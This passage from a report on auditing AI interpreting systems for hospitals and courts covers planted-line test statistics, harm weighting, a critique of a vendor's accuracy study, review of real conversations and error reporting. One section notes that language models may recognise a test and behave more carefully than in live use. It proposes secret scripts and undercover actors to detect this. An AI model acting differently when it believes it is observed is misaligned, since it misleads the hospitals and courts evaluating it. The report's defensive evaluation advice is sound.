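Sixty lines may also be too few to compare the system with a human interpreter. Suppose the interpreter flags 51 of the 60 and the system flags 45. Ten lines are flagged only by the interpreter and four only by the system. McNemar's test, which uses only those 14 lines, gives a statistic of 2.6, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With 180 lines and the same proportions, the statistic would be 7.7, and the hospital could be fairly confident that this interpreter was better than the system. It would still need to test several interpreters, since one may be unusually good.

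**False flags.** The share of correct flags in the audit is a poor estimate of the share in live use, because a much larger proportion of the audit's lines need a flag. Suppose the system wrongly flags 30 of the 600 ordinary lines, or 5%. If 20 of every 1,000 utterances in the clinic need a flag, as in the earlier example, about 23% of live flags will be correct. Allowing for uncertainty in the 5%, the share could be between 18% and 30%. With only 60 ordinary lines and 3 false flags, it could be between 10% and 47%, so the scripts need many ordinary lines.

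Each language needs its own full set of planted lines. If a system catches 58 of 60 lines in Spanish and 32 of 60 in Somali, its average of 75% is far from its result in either language. Dividing 60 lines among three languages leaves too few for a precise estimate. If the system catches 15 of 20 in one language, the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 89%. Briva-Iglesias also recommends reporting results by dialect, accent and task. Few hospitals could test 60 lines for every combination, but they can at least recruit actors with the accents their patients have.

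The panel should grade each planted line by how much harm it could cause if nobody flagged it. For example, 20 lines that could cause serious harm might count 10 points each, 20 that could cause moderate harm 3 points each, and 20 minor lines 1 point each.

| System | Serious lines caught | Moderate | Minor | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 15 | 18 | 75% | 65% |
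| B | 18 | 15 | 12 | 75% | 85% |

System B is the better choice for a hospital. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the hospital should publish the counts alongside the weighted score. It may also decide that some failures, such as failing to flag doubt about an allergy, disqualify a system regardless of its total score.

### What published evaluations measure

The interpreting company Boostlingo announced its own accuracy study in a press release, *New Study Helps Define How AI Interpreting Should Be Measured* (2026). Boostlingo sells both AI and human interpreting, and one of its engineers wrote the study. According to Boostlingo's *Measuring AI Interpreting Accuracy*, the study used 308 utterances in English and Spanish, 256 from real medical interpreting and 52 from a staged session. It compared two Boostlingo systems with Meta's open model SeamlessM4T and an unnamed commercial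 rival. Boostlingo's systems scored higher, and the largest gap was 87.3 to 69.5 on one metric.

The study has two strengths. Its audio includes interruptions and background noise, which most academic studies leave out, and the company published examples of failures. But it used three automatic metrics, BLEU, CometKiwi and GEMBA. BLEU counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, and GEMBA uses a language model to grade the output. Boostlingo's description mentions no score for disclosure. BLEU, like ChrF, would normally penalise a useful note. The people in the recordings also could not answer a clarification request.

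Boostlingo points out that the three metrics largely agreed, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one odd score. They could also agree because they all miss the same errors. Downie and Moorkens argue that such metrics measure how the output relates to the source, not whether the interpreting served its purpose in a particular situation. They accept the metrics for comparing systems but not as the only measure of quality.

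*8 Requirements for AI Medical Interpreting*, a sponsored post on Fierce Healthcare about Boostlingo's product, rightly advises buyers to ask "what happens when the system is uncertain". The post says that Boostlingo's customers can switch to a human interpreter, but gives no figures on how often the software detects that a switch is needed.

The trials of LingualAI and Google Translate didn't score disclosure either. Feinberg and colleagues counted a passage as linguistically correct only if the interpreter had translated it exactly as spoken, so an aside disclosing an approximation could have counted as a mistake. According to Cyberjustice Laboratory, Orange County's court reported human review and BLEU separately for Spanish and Vietnamese. The BLEU scores were close, at 66.21 and 63.71, but reviewers still found major errors in 4% of the Vietnamese. The court's approach is a good precedent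 for separate reporting, although it concerns written documents.

The SAFE-AI Task Force may eventually provide a standard test for disclosure. MultiLingual's *SAFE AI Task Force and CoSET Release "AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit"* describes the first part of a toolkit for buyers, which includes template tender wording that makes pilots and human backup mandatory. The task force left performance metrics to a second part. Until a standard exists, a buyer can write its own disclosure test into the tender.

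### When the test looks like a test

A system may do better in an audit than in the clinic. The vendor may have trained it on the test scripts or switched on extra checks for the audit. Advanced language models can also sometimes recognise a test from its content, and may behave more carefully when they do. A conversation is easy to recognise as a test when one line in twelve is a trap and an actor speaks with perfect diction.

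A hospital can make this less likely by keeping some scripts secret, using an ordinary staff account and spreading the planted lines more thinly. If one line in 50 were planted, the 60 planted lines would need 3,000 lines of conversation. With the staff's general agreement, the hospital could also send actors into the clinic as patients, at quiet times so that nobody loses an appointment. A court could do the same at its counter, but not in a real hearing.

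If the system flagged 45 of 60 planted lines in the open audit but only 12 of 24 similar lines with undercover actors, the difference would be 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 48. This would be good evidence that the audit overstated performance, but the interval is too wide to show by how much.

### Reviewing real conversations

No script will include every term patients use, so bilingual reviewers should also listen to real conversations. They need the original audio, because a transcript that contains "liberty disease" doesn't show what the doctor said. According to Slator's *How AI is Standardizing Interpreting Quality*, Boostlingo's chief executive, Bryan Forrester, said at a conference in March 2026 that quality checks on remote interpreting traditionally cover a small sample of calls. In California, nobody reviewed the court app's messages in languages other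 than Spanish.

A purely random sample would be an inefficient way to find missed disclosures. At the rates above, the system would miss 5 of the 20 utterances per 1,000 that need a flag, so reviewers would have to hear about 1,900 unflagged utterances to find ten misses. In family histories, if 100 utterances in 1,000 need a flag, they would have to hear only about 350. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on family histories, consent conversations, psychiatric assessments and, in courts, explanations of pleas. They still need a smaller random sample to find problems that nobody expected. Software could screen every recording for suspicious passages, but it may miss the same things as the interpreter.

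Recordings of these conversations may reveal an illness, a violent partner or someone's immigration status. Before giving the consent that Spulak recommends, people should therefore receive professionally translated information about how the court will use and store the data, and they should be able to opt out of storage. Anyone who refuses should still have an interpreter. People with the most to fear will probably refuse most often, so the sample will under-represent them. Scripted tests are the only practical way to cover their situations. Hospitals should also limit who can listen, and delete recordings once the period for review and complaints has passed.

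### Retesting after updates

An audit describes one version of a system on one date. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* specifies that its results apply to versions from February 2026. A company that runs its model online can change it overnight, so the contract should require notice of updates and a version number in every log. After each update, the hospital should rerun the scripts and add new ones.

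After an update, a hospital or court should compare the old and new results line by line, because totals can hide a change. Both versions might catch 45 of 60 planted lines, even if the new one misses eight that the old one caught and makes up for them with eight others. If the newly missed lines concern drug doses, the update has made the system more dangerous. The hospital or court should also retest after a change to the instructions or the glossary.

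### Why complaints are not enough

People complain about errors they notice, so a fall in complaints may mean only that the software has become more fluent. Spulak describes a pilot in which a translation tool routinely rendered "court" as various kinds of sports court. Visitors were confused, and the staff, who could not read the other language, did not understand why. That confusion was at least visible, but if *mama* becomes "mother", neither the patient nor the doctor has anything to report.

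Hospitals and courts still need a way to report the errors people find. In August 2026, the American patient-safety organisation ECRI extended its reporting network to AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The service is free and confidential, and has taken reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI now asks health workers to report suspected AI errors whether or not they reached a patient. Its experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and can issue hazard warnings to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. The network could link similar failures at different hospitals, even if each hospital has seen only one.

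ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for safety, quality or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision. The survey covered AI in general, and interpreting errors are probably harder to notice than most. The large share who were unsure is a good reason not to treat a lack of reports as evidence of safety.

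A useful report about interpreting would include the original audio, both language versions, the system's version number and any flag it gave. Describing the problem as a "wrong translation" would be too vague, because that could mean a missed disclosure or a plain mistake. The hospital should also check the patient's notes, since AI note-taking tools can copy an interpreter's errors into them. Courts fall outside ECRI's network, so they depend on the complaints procedure that Spulak recommends. They should decide in advance how to obtain the transcript of a disputed conversation, because without one there may be nothing to investigate.
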